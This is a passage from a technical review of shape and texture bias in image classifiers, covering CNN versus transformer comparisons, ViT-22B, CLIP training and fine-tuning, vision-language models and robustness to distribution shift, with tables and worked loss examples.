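ResNet-50 dates from 2015, so comparing it with a transformer also compares an old training recipe with a new one. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024) instead used ConvNeXt, a CNN from 2022 that matches transformers in accuracy. They compared a ConvNeXt with 89 million weights and a ViT with 87 million under two kinds of training. One pair of models was trained on labelled images, first from ImageNet-21K and then from standard ImageNet, and both models reached 85.5 per cent accuracy. The other pair was trained with CLIP on 400 million captioned web images.

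When trained on labels, the ViT had a shape bias of 39.8 per cent and the ConvNeXt, a CNN, had 33.3 per cent. When trained on captions, they scored 46.4 and 45.9 per cent. Using a transformer instead of a CNN therefore added 6.5 points with labels but only 0.5 with captions. Switching from labels to captions added 6.6 points for the ViT and 12.6 for the ConvNeXt. All four networks scored far below humans, who scored about 96 per cent.

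The researchers also tested other sizes. These are the results for networks that learned from labels, all of them on the same two datasets:

| Size | ConvNeXt weights | ConvNeXt shape bias | ViT weights | ViT shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 million | 31.6% | 22 million | 35.0% |
| Base | 89 million | 33.3% | 87 million | 39.8% |
| Large | 198 million | 39.8% | 304 million | 51.3% |
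| Huge | 350 million | 41.3% | 632 million | 57.1% |

Shape bias rises with model size in both columns, and much more steeply for the transformers. The training images stay the same, so the rise cannot come from additional data. The number of weights does not explain why the transformers score higher, because the smallest ViT, with 22 million weights, scores higher than a ConvNeXt with four times as many. However, the two families have different training recipes, and the networks were ready-made, so their training data could not be controlled.

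Transformers do not always have a higher shape bias than CNNs. Among the largest networks trained on captions, the ConvNeXt, a CNN, had a shape bias of 67.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the ViT. The effect of attention therefore seems to depend on the training method and data.

The networks with more shape bias also did not give steadier answers when the object's size in the picture changed. When Vishniakov and colleagues enlarged the pictures threefold and kept only the centre, the label-trained ViT's accuracy fell from 85.5 to 54.8 per cent, while the matching ConvNeXt's fell only to 68.5 per cent. This is a rough test of tolerance to size, because enlargement also removes the object's surroundings and sometimes much of the object, but it shows that a higher shape score can go with less invariance.

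### ViT-22B

The best-known result for scale comes from ViT-22B, a vision transformer with about 22 billion weights, compared with about 4 billion in the largest earlier one. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues built it at Google and described it in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). The model splits a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches and passes them through 48 layers.

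Google trained the network on roughly 4 billion images from its internal JFT collection, which a partly automatic process had labelled using about 30,000 categories. This initial training made about three passes through the images and used no captions. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies on ImageNet at resolutions of 224, 384 and 560 pixels.

The 384-pixel version had a shape bias of 87 per cent, which the researchers described as the highest yet recorded for a machine-learning model. The result shows that a network can reach a high shape bias from labelled pictures alone, without captions or repainted textures.

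The 30-point gap between ViT-22B and the largest ViT in the table above could come from any of several differences or from a combination of them. ViT-22B has about 34 times as many weights, and it was trained on nearly 300 times as many different images and on more categories. The version that scored 87 per cent also used a higher image resolution.

Published comparisons of large models usually have this problem, because laboratories tend to give their largest networks the most data. The table above is some of the better evidence that size matters by itself, but it only covers networks with up to 632 million weights, trained on up to 14 million pictures. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* also tested ResNets trained on 300 million JFT pictures, and the larger ones did not consistently choose shape more often than the smaller ones. Isolating the effect of size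 at the scale of ViT-22B would require training smaller transformers on the same 4 billion pictures and fine-tuning them at the same resolution before measuring their shape bias. Dehghani and colleagues compared ViT-22B with a smaller model trained on the same data, and the larger network did better, but that test measured depth estimation rather than shape bias.

### Mistakes on the same images

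A shape bias close to the human figure would mean more if the network also failed on the images that people find hard. Two classifiers that each label 80 out of 100 pictures correctly might fail on the same 20 or on largely different ones. Error consistency measures this overlap with a kappa of the same form as the one for agreement between raters, where agreement now means that both classifiers are right about an image or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p_1 and p_2, the agreement expected by chance is

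c_exp = p_1 p_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)

Two classifiers with 80 per cent accuracy would agree on 68 per cent of images by chance. If, on 100 images, they share 8 of the 20 mistakes each makes, they agree on 76 per cent, and κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) applied this measure to 52 models and 90 people. They used 17 datasets, which included sketches, silhouettes, cue-conflict images, and photographs with noise, blur or altered colours. People saw each image for the same short time as in the original cue-conflict experiment. The models included 24 standard CNNs, five vision transformers, CLIP and several CNNs with very large training sets.

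The largest gains in accuracy came from larger training sets. Transformers trained on about a million pictures beat standard CNNs, and a larger transformer trained on 14 million exceeded average human accuracy. But standard CNNs trained on between 14 million and 940 million pictures also beat a small transformer trained on one million. A regression analysis found a separate benefit from transformers, though architecture mattered less than data. The comparison with humans applies only to brief glimpses, and people might have done better with a longer look.

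More accurate models made mistakes more like people's, but only on some datasets. On five of them (sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. On the other 12, where the best models were already more accurate than people, error consistency did not increase with accuracy. CLIP did best among the models with large training sets, closely followed by standard CNNs trained on 940 million images. Models therefore do not need an attention-based architecture to make fairly human-like errors on sketches and outlines.

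The same paper compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with four other networks. Each figure is the error consistency between the ResNet-50 and the network named on the left:

| | Sketches | Repainted pictures | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, another CNN | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S, a transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
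| BagNet with nine-pixel patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

On every dataset, the ResNet-50's mistakes were more similar to those of a transformer trained on the same pictures than to those of an identical ResNet-50 trained on repainted ones, though the two figures for silhouettes are almost equal. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that flexible networks find the same shortcuts in the same dataset, whatever their architecture. The BagNet is too restricted to find them all, which would explain its lower figures. But it comes close to the transformer on cue-conflict images, and the researchers acknowledge that their hypothesis could be wrong.

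Tuli and colleagues asked whether networks confuse the same categories that people do. Error consistency treats mistaking a car for a truck the same as mistaking it for a dog, though the first is a more human error. On cue-conflict images, the transformers were closer to people in which categories they got wrong, while the ResNet was closer in what it mistook them for. Tuli and colleagues point out that shape bias cannot reveal such differences because it leaves out most errors.

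Results for ViT-22B were also divided. All three fine-tuned versions did well on the tests from the 2021 study, but the 560-pixel version had the highest error consistency with humans, the 384-pixel version came closest to human accuracy on each kind of image, and the 224-pixel version had the highest accuracy on shifted images.

### High shape bias in smaller CNNs

Changing the training of an ordinary CNN can produce a high shape bias, so neither transformers nor scale is necessary. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures is one example, and several other methods also raise the score.

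The simplest way to change a network's texture bias is data augmentation, which alters the training pictures at random. According to Tuli and colleagues, a 2020 study by Hermann and colleagues found that colour distortion, noise and blur considerably reduced texture bias in ImageNet CNNs, while random cropping, a standard step in training, increased it. Cropping probably has this effect because it often cuts through an object's outline but leaves a good sample of its texture.

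Tuli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet and a transformer on pictures altered by rotation, blur, noise, colour changes, edge filtering and blank rectangles. Shape bias rose in both, and ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, more so for the ResNet. The ResNet's error consistency with people also fell, which shows that a method can increase a network's shape bias while making its mistakes less like human ones.

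Geirhos and colleagues found another case in which augmentation explained a benefit that had seemed to come from training without labels. Networks trained with SimCLR, which uses no labels, were unusually robust to noise and low contrast, but networks trained with labels and the same augmentations were just as robust.

Adversarial training also raises shape bias, and in the 2021 comparison stronger training always raised it further. But it also made the networks worse at handling random degradations, and rotating the images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50 per cent. These networks had some of the highest shape biases among the 52 models, but they lacked the robustness that people expected shape bias to bring.

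Training with noise can greatly increase shape bias, even without adversarial training. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), turned image generators into classifiers. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures that match a text description. To classify a picture, the researchers added noise to it, had the model remove the noise under each candidate label, and chose the label that gave the best reconstruction. Google's Imagen reached a shape bias of 99 per cent, but it is a very large model trained on captions, so the effect of noise can't be separated from that of scale. However, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the same kind of noise rose from 21 to 78 per cent without attention or a larger dataset.

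*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* instead trains models on images that change to mimic the development of human vision. Newborns see poorly, and their visual acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour perception improve over years. The paper reports that the resulting models relied more on shape than much larger models trained on far more data. Its median-based score is not directly comparable with ViT-22B's 87 per cent.

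Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, took their training signal from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness at each pixel. A uniform surface produces no signal, while edges produce a strong one when something moves. The researchers used a ResNet-34 that had learned from event recordings of ImageNet as a teacher for a second ResNet-34, which saw ordinary colour photographs. The second network learned from both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities, by minimising

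L = (1 − α) L_label + α T² L_teacher

L_label measures the student's error against the correct label, and L_teacher measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. T makes both sets of probabilities less extreme, so the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher considered plausible. With α = 0.2 and T = 3, L_label has a weight of 0.8 and L_teacher has a weight of 1.8.

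Shape bias rose from 21.2 to 37.5 per cent, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9 to 69.7 per cent. The gain in shape bias was modest compared with the other methods, and the network remained far from human performance. The recordings came from photographs on a monitor, so they lacked the depth cues that a moving camera gets from a real scene.

### Fine detail as a possible common cause

Blur, noise and infant vision all reduce fine detail, and the larger patches of some transformers may do the same. Texture usually consists of finer patterns than an object's outline, so a network that cannot rely on fine detail would have to use the outline more. This same mechanism would explain many of these results.

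The case for noise is stronger than it may appear, because most of the contrast in a photograph is in its coarse patterns. According to Kihara and colleagues, the power in ImageNet pictures falls roughly as 1/f^2.46, where f is spatial frequency, or how closely packed a pattern is. A pattern ten times as fine then has about 1/290 of the power. Noise that is equally strong at every frequency therefore hides fine detail long before it hides the outline, much as blur does.

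The event-camera results fit less well. Power in the event recordings falls only as 1/f^1.48, or about thirtyfold for a pattern ten times as fine, so they contain relatively more fine-scale power than photographs do. This is because sharp edges are also fine-scale features. The recordings mostly lose colour and the brightness of uniform surfaces.

Kihara and colleagues also compared several ways of training the same ResNet-34. When they added fine-grained noise to test pictures, the ordinary network lost 29.6 points of accuracy. A network whose teacher had learned from edge drawings lost 35.5 points, yet it had a higher shape bias (27.0 per cent) and recognised more sketches than the ordinary network. An adversarially trained network lost only 1.5 points but recognised fewer sketches than the ordinary network. Ignoring fine detail and using shape can therefore occur separately.

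Training on repainted pictures is another exception. The paintings may contain plenty of fine detail, but it doesn't predict the label. Random cropping has the reverse effect because it leaves texture informative but makes outlines incomplete. ViT-22B reached its 87 per cent with sharper pictures than most networks receive.

A more likely common cause is how well texture predicts the label during training, compared with shape. Removing fine detail or replacing it with misleading detail makes texture less useful. This would explain why the training pictures matter so much in the comparisons above and why very different architectures can reach similar scores. It might also apply to ViT-22B, if its 4 billion training pictures show each category with more varied surfaces than ImageNet does, but the published results do not test that.

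A ResNet-50 trained on 1.28 million repainted pictures has a shape bias of 81 per cent, only six points below ViT-22B. Kihara and colleagues point out that the same style-transfer procedure produced both the repainted pictures and the cue-conflict images, so this network trained on something close to the test. ViT-22B had no such preparation, so its score is stronger evidence of general learning, but the scores alone don't show this difference.

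## Training on images with captions

Captions are the other common explanation for why recent networks use shape more. An ImageNet label is a position in a list of 1,000 classes, so it contains no information about what a tabby has in common with a lynx or a plush cat, whereas the words of a caption recur across millions of other captions. Training a vision model on images paired with free text, instead of labels from a fixed list, is called language supervision. Its best-known form is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

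### Matching images to captions

CLIP trains two networks together. The image encoder, a ResNet or a vision transformer, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The text encoder, a transformer, turns a caption into an embedding with the same number of entries. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the products gives their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1.

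At each step the training program takes a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the similarity s_ij between every image i and every caption j. The N true pairs lie on the diagonal of the resulting N × N matrix, and the other N² − N combinations are mismatches. The program then adjusts both encoders to reduce a loss with two halves:

L_image = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ]

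L_text = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji/τ) ]

L = (L_image + L_text) / 2

The first half of the loss treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the captions as the options. The second half does the reverse, so the loss is symmetric. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities, and CLIP learns it along with the weights.

Suppose a batch has three pairs and τ is 0.1, so that a similarity of 0.3 becomes a score of 3. Partway through training, the scores might be:

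| | "a cat asleep on the sofa" | "pencil drawing of an elephant" | "my son's toy truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Elephant drawing | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Toy truck photograph | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For the cat photograph, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 23.8. The correct caption gets 20.1/23.8, or 84 per cent of the probability, and contributes −log 0.84, or 0.17, to the loss. The correct captions for the other two images get 67 per cent each and contribute 0.41 each, so L_image is 0.33. Down the columns, the correct images get 84, 58 and 79 per cent, and L_text is 0.32. The total loss is about 0.32, compared with 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) for random guessing. The elephant column has the highest loss because the cat and truck images also match the elephant caption slightly, so the next adjustment will push those two images away from it.

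OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, where random guessing gives a loss of 10.4. The temperature τ is essential with so many options, because at τ = 1 a perfect match with a similarity of 1 would get only about 0.02 per cent of the probability, even if every mismatch scored −1.

Radford and colleagues first tried to train a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because many different texts can accompany the same picture. A simpler version that predicted which words occurred, regardless of their order, learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times as fast. Switching from predicting words to matching captions with images made training another four times as efficient.

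### Classifying with sentences

A trained CLIP model can classify pictures without a final layer for a fixed list of classes. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a teapot", and the text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding. CLIP then chooses the class whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples from the dataset. CLIP does the same matching in training, where each batch works like a tiny dataset with 32,768 classes and one picture of each.

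The sentences matter because a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet includes both the bird and the machine called a crane, and "boxer" could be a dog or an athlete. Radford and colleagues found that the "photo of" sentence raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the class name alone. Averaging the embeddings of 80 different sentences per class added another 3.5 points. The best CLIP model reached 76.2 per cent, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs.

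### Why captions might favour shape

ImageNet's elephant classes consist mostly of photographs of real elephants, nearly all of which have wrinkled grey skin. People who write captions also use the word "elephant" for children's drawings, plush toys and logos. These images share little texture, but most of them show a trunk and large ears. A network that has to match all of them to the same word should gain more from learning the outline than from learning the skin texture.

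However, captions also describe patterns and materials, so a network has to encode stripes and wool to match "striped woollen scarf" to its picture. The loss also only requires the network to tell the right caption from the others in the batch. If a batch contains only one photograph of an elephant, the network may be able to pick out its caption from the grey wrinkles alone.

The more serious difficulty is that the argument depends on the pictures as much as on the text. If the drawing, the toy and the logo all had the class label "elephant", training an ordinary classifier on them would encourage it to use the outline for the same reason, without any sentences. Captions make such a mixture easier to collect because nobody has to label it by hand, but they don't necessarily help a network learn from it.

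### CLIP's cue-conflict scores

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of CLIP models on the original cue-conflict images. The models chose among sentences for the 16 categories. In the table, "usable answers" match either the shape or the texture, and the number after the slash in a transformer's name is its patch size in pixels. EVA02-CLIP is a family of larger models trained by a similar method.

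| Network | Trained on | Shape bias | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 22.3% | 67% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K labels | 45.4% | 64% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Captions | 19.7% | 78% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | Captions | 25.5% | 75% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Captions | 61.0% | 84% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | Captions | 61.5% | 87% |
| EVA02-CLIP-E/14+, 5 billion weights | Captions | 65.6% | 91% |
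| EVA02-CLIP-8B, 8 billion weights | Captions | 58.3% | 92% |

The CLIP ResNet-50 learned from the same 400 million image-caption pairs as the CLIP ViT-L/14, with the same loss, yet it has a third of the shape bias and scores no higher than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. Training on captioned web images is therefore not enough to produce a high shape bias. The ViT-L/14 is much larger than the ResNet-50 as well as being a transformer, so this comparison can't show whether size or architecture made the difference.

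Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, appear to contradict this by reporting that CLIP models with CNN encoders also have a strong shape bias. But their CNNs included ConvNeXt, and Vishniakov and colleagues likewise found that captions raised ConvNeXt's score to nearly that of a matched transformer. The obstacle seems to be something about ResNet's older design, or its size, rather than convolution in general.

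Data augmentation probably does not explain the transformers' scores, because CLIP's only augmentation was random cropping, which tends to increase texture bias in CNNs.

Larger CLIP models do not always have a higher shape bias. The larger of the two EVA02 models in the table has a shape bias 7 points lower than the smaller one. The drop remains when unusable answers are counted. Multiplying shape bias by the share of usable answers shows that the larger model named the shape for 53.5 per cent of the images, 6 points less than the smaller one, and the texture for 38 per cent, 7 points more.

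Tu and colleagues also compared two models trained on 80 million captioned images. The larger, a ViT-L/14, had a shape bias of 54 per cent, 9 points below the smaller ViT-B/32. They conclude that size alone does not explain CLIP's shape bias and suggest that the image-text objective may. But the two models also differ in patch size, and larger patches tend to go with more shape bias. In their own later measurements, a CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 57.5 per cent and a ViT-B/16 of the same size class scored 47.3. Patch size could therefore account for the whole 9-point difference between the first two models. Even if size were irrelevant, the training images could explain the shape bias instead of the objective.

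### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

Standard fine-tuning on ImageNet, with a new final layer for the 1,000 classes, removes much of CLIP's shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues found that a fine-tuned version of the 336-pixel ViT-L/14 had a shape bias of 32.1 per cent, about half that of the original.

ImageNet's photographs might seem the obvious culprit, since they are what changed. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, an extended version of their earlier study, tested this by fine-tuning the same two CLIP models on ImageNet in several ways:

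| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 57.5% | 47.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on class labels | 40.1% | 34.5% |
| Fine-tuning with a contrastive image-text loss | 56.1% | 44.8% |
| CoOp | 54.9% | 47.2% |
| Tip-Adapter | 57.9% | 48.7% |

Models trained on ImageNet pictures with the contrastive loss kept almost all of their shape bias, so the pictures alone are not enough to destroy it. Tu and colleagues think the link between image and text embeddings may sustain the bias, and they cite the last two rows as further support. Those rows are weak evidence because both methods leave CLIP's image encoder unchanged and so were unlikely to change the score much. CoOp learns a better prompt, and Tip-Adapter adds a small module that compares new pictures with stored examples.

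The contrastive row is better evidence, but it may only reflect that contrastive fine-tuning changes the encoder less than ordinary fine-tuning does. Contrastive fine-tuning starts with text embeddings that already fit the images, whereas ordinary fine-tuning adds a final layer that is not yet fitted to the encoder. Either way, the experiment is about how a network keeps an existing shape bias, not how it acquires one.

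Image resolution during fine-tuning also affects shape bias. Tu and colleagues compared seven pairs of fine-tuned CLIP models. The two models in each pair had the same encoder but different input sizes. In every pair, the model fine-tuned on larger images had 6 to 12 points less shape bias. A ViT-B/32 scored 45 per cent after fine-tuning at 224 pixels and 33 per cent at 384. The models fine-tuned on larger images were usually slightly more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs but always less accurate on repainted ones.

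The extra fine detail in sharper pictures may explain this result, but it may lower shape bias only when it helps with the training task. It would help with ImageNet's many dog breeds, which differ in their coats, and would help less with captions that just say "dog". OpenAI made its 336-pixel ViT-L/14 by training the 224-pixel model on captions for one more pass at the higher resolution, and the two models have almost the same shape bias. This explanation fits the earlier evidence that shape bias depends on how well texture predicts the training target, but a single pair of caption-trained models is thin support for it.

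### Asking a vision-language model about shape or texture

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Many VLMs contain a CLIP image encoder whose weights stay fixed. A small connecting network converts the encoder's output into a form that a language model can process alongside the user's question.

Gavrikov and colleagues gave the cue-conflict images to VLMs from 2023 and early 2024, among them several versions of the open model LLaVA, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and OpenAI's GPT-4V. In one task, the models chose which of 16 lettered options best described the image. In another, they wrote a short description, and a separate program matched it to the closest category. Average shape bias was 61.6 per cent for the multiple-choice task and 63.9 per cent for the descriptions, far above the ImageNet ResNet-50's and far below people's. VLMs with larger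 language models did not consistently show more shape bias.

The researchers directly compared 11 VLMs with the vision encoders inside them. Shape bias was higher in five of the VLMs and lower in six. Only four differences were statistically significant, two in each direction, and the largest changes were a rise of 7.4 points and a fall of 9.5. The language model clearly changes some of the answers, but it doesn't reliably push them towards shape, so the comparison doesn't support, as a general rule, the researchers' description of VLMs as more inclined towards shape than their encoders.

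In the next experiment, telling the models to "identify the primary texture in the image" usually lowered their shape bias. Asking for the primary shape had less effect, probably because the models already favoured shape under a neutral prompt. The researchers then had another language model write prompts, told it the resulting shape bias and accuracy, and let it try again. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the best prompts lowered shape bias to 49 per cent or raised it to 72 per cent, compared with 68 per cent under a neutral prompt, with little effect on the share of usable answers. The researchers searched for these prompts on the test images themselves, so the range may not hold for new images.

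Changing the image affected shape bias much more than changing the prompt did. Adding noise to the image raised the same model's shape bias to 91.7 per cent, and shuffling small squares of it lowered the bias to 6.1 per cent, though both changes reduced accuracy. People are also hard to steer by instruction. In the original cue-conflict study, participants told to report the texture still had a shape bias of about 70 per cent.

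The image encoder never receives the prompt, so its output for a given picture is the same whether the question is about shape or texture. If changing the prompt changes the answer from "cat" to "elephant", that output must have contained information about both. A shape bias of 68 per cent therefore partly reflects how the language model uses the encoder's output.

Gavrikov and colleagues found another sign of this in the answer probabilities of three of the VLMs. The models put nearly all the probability on one option and almost none on the option for the other cue. For one version of LLaVA, the shape and texture options were the two most probable for only 17.7 per cent of the images. From these answers alone, the model would seem to have detected only one cue.

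The same point applies to CLIP without a language model attached. Part of the loss of shape bias after ordinary fine-tuning could come from the new final layer, which learns to use whichever features best separate ImageNet's classes, even if the encoder still represents objects' outlines. A network may still hold information about both shape and texture, whether its shape-bias score is low or high.

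The VLM's task somewhat resembles that of Arend and Reeves's subjects, who could match either the light from a patch or the colour of the paper, depending on the instruction. The difference is that those subjects separated a surface from the light falling on it, while the VLM chooses between two category names that both fit the picture.

### Adding language to ordinary training

A cleaner test would add language to a network's training without changing the images. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this on small datasets in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, using two methods that don't use captions for individual images.

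In explicit guidance, a frozen language model turns a written description of each class into an embedding. For every batch, the training program calculates how similar each picture's features are to every other picture's (the matrix S_v) and how similar the corresponding class descriptions are (S_l). It then adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

L = L_label + λ (1/N²) ‖S_v − S_l‖²

The double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices. If the descriptions of a cat and a dog have a similarity of 0.7 but the network's features for pictures of them have a similarity of 0.2, that pair adds (0.2 − 0.7)², or 0.25, to the sum. The network learns which classes resemble one another, as well as which class each picture belongs to. The language model is used only during training.

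Implicit guidance inserts frozen layers from a language model between the image encoder and the final classifier, without adding a penalty. The visual features have to pass through these layers.

To test for texture bias, Gowda and colleagues made cue-conflict images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures. Both kinds of guided network chose the shape category more often than the ordinary network, and both lost less accuracy as the researchers replaced more of a picture's texture. The guided and ordinary networks trained on the same pictures, so the training images cannot explain the difference. This is the most direct evidence here that language alone can increase the use of shape.

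Whether the meaning of the language was responsible is less clear. The researchers tested this by giving classes the wrong descriptions, and conclude that explicit guidance works through semantic content. On a dataset of faces where hair colour was a misleading clue to the label, explicit guidance raised accuracy from 61.3 to 72.1 per cent. The wrong descriptions still raised it to 68.9 per cent, about 70 per cent of the original gain. Implicit guidance reached 75.9 per cent on the same faces, and 70.9 per cent when the researchers scrambled the language model's weights. But on a dataset that mixes photographs with sketches and paintings, wrong descriptions removed most of the benefit. These tests all measured accuracy, so they don't show how much of the change in shape bias depended on meaning.

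The experiment also differs greatly from CLIP's training. Each class had only one description, so a sketch and a photograph of an elephant came with the same text, whereas real captions vary. The main results come from a ResNet-18, a small CNN. With larger networks and 100 ImageNet classes, explicit guidance raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 9 points but that of a vision transformer by only 1.4. The researchers suggest that attention may already capture some of what the language adds. If so, the effect could be even smaller in the large transformers whose shape bias needs explaining.

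### Captions and the pictures that came with them

Released CLIP models differ from ImageNet classifiers in their use of text, their loss, their training images and often their architecture. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that CLIP's mistakes were unusually similar to people's, and they tried to separate the effects of some of these differences. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images without captions, was very accurate on shifted images, but its mistakes were less like people's, so a large dataset was not enough to explain the similarity. They also had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained a new ResNet-50 on those labels, but the network was no more robust. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's loss did very badly on shifted images. They concluded that the loss and the architecture interact, and that neither alone explains CLIP's results.

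These experiments measured robustness and patterns of error, not shape bias, and none of them kept CLIP's pictures the same while removing its captions. The relabelling experiment came closest to the reverse, since it used only ImageNet photographs to pass on some of what CLIP had learned. Its failure could mean that the benefit came from the web pictures, or that class labels carry too little information to convey what CLIP had learned from text.

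Comparing more released models would not solve the problem, because OpenAI used the captions to choose CLIP's training images. It searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly words and names from Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each query. This roughly balanced the collection across a far wider range of subjects than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This selection may have brought in drawings, toys and logos, which make outlines useful for recognizing objects. A network trained on those images could have benefited even if it never processed the text.

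Captions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a preference for shape. ViT-22B and DINOv2 developed one without captions, while the CLIP ResNet-50 was trained on captions and did not. Captions may still help a suitable network, but measuring how much requires training the same architecture on the same images with and without the text. Researchers have run such experiments, though mainly to explain CLIP's accuracy under distribution shift.

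## Robustness to distribution shift and its source in training data

CLIP loses much less accuracy than earlier classifiers on images unlike those in the training set, and researchers have tested whether this robustness comes from its training captions or its training images.

### Five shifted versions of ImageNet

Most of this work uses five test sets that share classes with ImageNet:

- ImageNetV2 repeats the procedure that produced ImageNet's validation set, with new photographs. The shift comes from small differences in how online workers selected them.
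- ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of objects from ImageNet's classes.
- ObjectNet contains photographs of real objects. Online workers turned the objects to random angles, placed them against random backgrounds and photographed them from varied viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
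- ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

Nobody altered these pictures by computer, unlike the noisy or blurred images in many other tests.

ObjectNet is the closest of the five to a test of constancy, because the viewing angle changes while the kind of object stays the same, although the background changes too. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch replace the object with a depiction of it. ImageNetV2 differs very little from ImageNet, and people can do equally well on the old and new photographs, yet most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the new ones.

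### Accuracy beyond the prediction

A network that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the shifted sets as well, so a high shifted score may only mean that the network is good overall. Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a correction in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They fitted a curve β to networks trained on ImageNet, which predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. The effective robustness of a network f is its accuracy beyond that prediction:

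ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

On ImageNetV2, β(75%) is about 63 per cent. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP's accuracy falls only about 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. A CLIP model with 75 per cent on ImageNet would therefore score about 69 per cent on ImageNetV2, for an effective robustness of about 6 points (69 − 63). OpenAI's best CLIP model fits this pattern, with 76.2 per cent on ImageNet and 70.1 per cent on ImageNetV2.

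The curve becomes a straight line if both accuracies are put on a logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)):

logit(β(x)) = w logit(x) + b

This scale allows for the fact that accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. If w is 1 and the line passes through 75 per cent on ImageNet and 63 per cent on the shifted test set, it predicts about 84 per cent on the shifted set for a network that scores 90 per cent on ImageNet. A loss of 6 points would be normal for that network but unusually small for one at 75 per cent, which would be expected to lose 12.

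Taori and colleagues found that most existing methods for making networks robust gave no effective robustness on natural distribution shifts. Among networks more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, though training on more data did not always give effective robustness.

A larger dataset usually contains different kinds of picture as well as more of them. To isolate the effect of quantity, Taori and colleagues, and Miller and colleagues in a 2021 study, trained networks on random fractions of the same dataset. Smaller fractions lowered accuracy on both the original and shifted test sets but left the networks on the same line relating the two. Changes of architecture or training algorithm rarely moved a network off the line either, according to the summary of the 2021 study in *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues,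 2022). Radford and colleagues also found that the architecture and size of CLIP models did not affect their effective robustness.

Scale still helps in absolute terms. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues found that larger vision transformers did better on shifted images, by about as much as their ImageNet accuracy predicted. ObjectNet was a partial exception at the largest scale, where ViT-22B beat the previous largest model by 2.8 points, compared with only 0.3 points on ImageNet.

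### The same photographs with captions or labels

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the captions, the sentences that describe the classes at test time, and the contrastive loss. The experiments with random fractions of the training data had already ruled out the number of images.

To test the effect of captions, the researchers needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they used the old web addresses to recover the titles, descriptions and tags that people had posted with them. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 photographs with this text, which includes the class name for 94 per cent of them.

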